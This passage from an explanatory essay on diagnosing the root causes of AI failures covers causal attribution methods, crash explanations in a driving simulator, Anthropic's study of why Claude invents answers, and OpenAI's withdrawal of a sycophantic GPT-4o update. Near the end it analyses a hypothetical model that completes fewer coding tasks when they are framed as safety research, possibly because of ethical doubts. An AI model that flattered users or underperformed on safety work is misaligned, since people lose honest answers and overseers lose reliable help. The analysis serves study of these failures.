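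*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that hidden common causes can make root causes hard to identify. Its method compares data from before and after a fault to look for the parts of the system whose behaviour changed. If a hidden factor affects both X and Y, a fault in X alone can produce exactly the same data as faults in both. Further statistical tests can sometimes rule out the single fault, but often several sets of root causes still fit the data.

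A root cause can occur partway through a chain of events. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, describe a chain of four events in which each can happen only if the previous one did. The first has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The second always follows it, the third follows the second once in 1,000 times, and the fourth follows the third once in 100 times. They count both the first and the third as root causes because both were very surprising, so an investigator who stopped at the first would miss the third.

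None of this resolves the case of the missed emergency. Neither the alarm nor the instruction meets Lu and colleagues' first condition alone, but both together do, and the pair is the root cause under their definition. Adding a variable for a suppressed signal doesn't single out the alarm, because the definition has no step that holds that variable fixed. The definition is therefore more useful for identifying what needed repair than for determining whether the network blocked the alarm or skipped it.

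### Crashes in a driving simulator

The most complete results come from a setting where investigators can easily rerun every failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that steers a simulated car around obstacles. Their causal model has one yes/no variable for each obstacle and one for whether the original crash happens again.

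A crash can have two kinds of explanation. A *sufficient* explanation is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. A *necessary* explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the full scene prevents it. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient, but so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore did not prevent the crash. Removing 1 and 3 together did, although those two would not have caused it by themselves. Engineers need a sufficient explanation to reproduce a crash and a necessary one to prevent it.

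Testing every set of obstacles takes too long, so the method first tries removing each of 50 random sets. It ranks each obstacle by the size of the smallest set containing it whose removal prevented the crash. It then removes obstacles in that order until the crash disappears, and puts back any whose removal made no difference. Yaacov and colleagues tested this on 15 track designs with 100 crashes each. The method needed fewer simulations on average than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the reduction ranged from less than 5 per cent to about 80 per cent.

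They then used the necessary explanations to find small changes to a scene that would prevent the crash. In the simpler simulator, both this method and random changes worked every time. In the harder one, this method worked more often than random changes or an earlier method called DeCaF. Its altered scenes were also closer to the original in almost every setting.

These tests rule out an obstacle that was merely present, because putting it back does not bring the crash back. But a crash counts as "prevented" if the car no longer fails in the same way, even if it hits a different obstacle instead. The model also treats the steering network as a black box, so it can show that obstacles 1 and 3 mattered, but not whether the network failed to register them or chose a bad path around them.

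### Prompt, computation and training

A model's failure may have causes in the prompt, the network's computation, and the training that produced the network, all at the same time. If the triage assistant's alarm failed to sound, for example, the developer could test for each cause.

| Where the cause may lie | Test | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Reword the message but keep the emergency | Which activations respond to the wording |
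| Computation | Patch in the alarm's activations | Why training produced an alarm that misses this message |
| Training | Retrain without the suspected examples | Whether they affected this particular message |

Companies that run AI agents need at least a rough way to sort failures by cause. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for a food-delivery company. An external language model reviews each confirmed failure and attributes it to the agent's own model, its written procedures, its tools or the surrounding software. Only failures attributed to the agent's model are used for further training. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent. This is good evidence that the process works as a whole, but weaker evidence that any one diagnosis is correct, since the rate could fall even if many diagnoses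 were wrong.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's best-known investigation, examined the network's computation to find out why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes things up. The researchers found features that make the model decline to answer by default, and "known answer" features that switch this refusal off when the model recognises a name. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers attribute this error to his name being familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper he had written.

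Missing information alone can't explain such errors. The model had no information about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, and it normally declined to say which sport he played. When they activated the "known answer" features, it replied that he played chess, which shows that these features can cause an invented answer. A direct test of whether they caused the Karpathy error is to suppress them on that prompt and see whether the model then declines to answer. Neither experiment would show which part of training led a familiar name to switch off the refusal. The researchers also say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

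A 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update combined several changes to training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

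The previous version behaved better, so we can be fairly confident that something in the update caused the problem. The comparison doesn't show which change was responsible, or whether it took several. Fully separating the effects of three changes would require eight training runs, one for each combination. Before fully withdrawing the update, OpenAI also reduced the problem by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Editing a prompt can therefore reduce a fault that came from training, so a successful edit is not evidence that the old prompt was the cause.

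Comparing a model's results on the same tasks under different prompts can isolate an effect of the prompt. Suppose a model completes 10 per cent of a set of coding tasks when the prompt describes them as safety research, and 16 per cent of the same tasks when the prompt describes them as an attempt to make models more capable. Because the tasks are identical, the gap can't be due to safety work being harder.

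The framing is then a general cause of unfinished work, but probably not the cause of any particular unfinished item. Out of every 100 items, the model leaves 90 unfinished under the safety framing and 84 under the other framing. It would therefore have finished at least 6 of those 90 under the other framing, and at most 16, because it finishes only 16 items in total under that framing. This puts the chance that the safety framing caused the model to leave a given one of the 90 unfinished between about 7 and 18 per cent. If the safety framing never helps the model finish an item (the monotonicity assumption again), the chance is about 7 per cent.

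If the model also expresses ethical doubts about the tasks on which it does worst, the doubts may lead it to do less, or the tasks may prompt both the doubts and the poor work. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to change the doubts while keeping the task and its framing fixed, for instance by intervening on activations that represent the doubts.

None of these tests would show what in training made the model respond to the framing. If the gap appeared during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, the laboratory would know when the behaviour developed but not which of the many things that happen during that stage caused it. To find out, it would have to repeat the stage with one suspected cause removed, preferably more than once, because two runs of the same training can turn out differently. Smaller models would make this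 cheaper, but they might never develop the behaviour.
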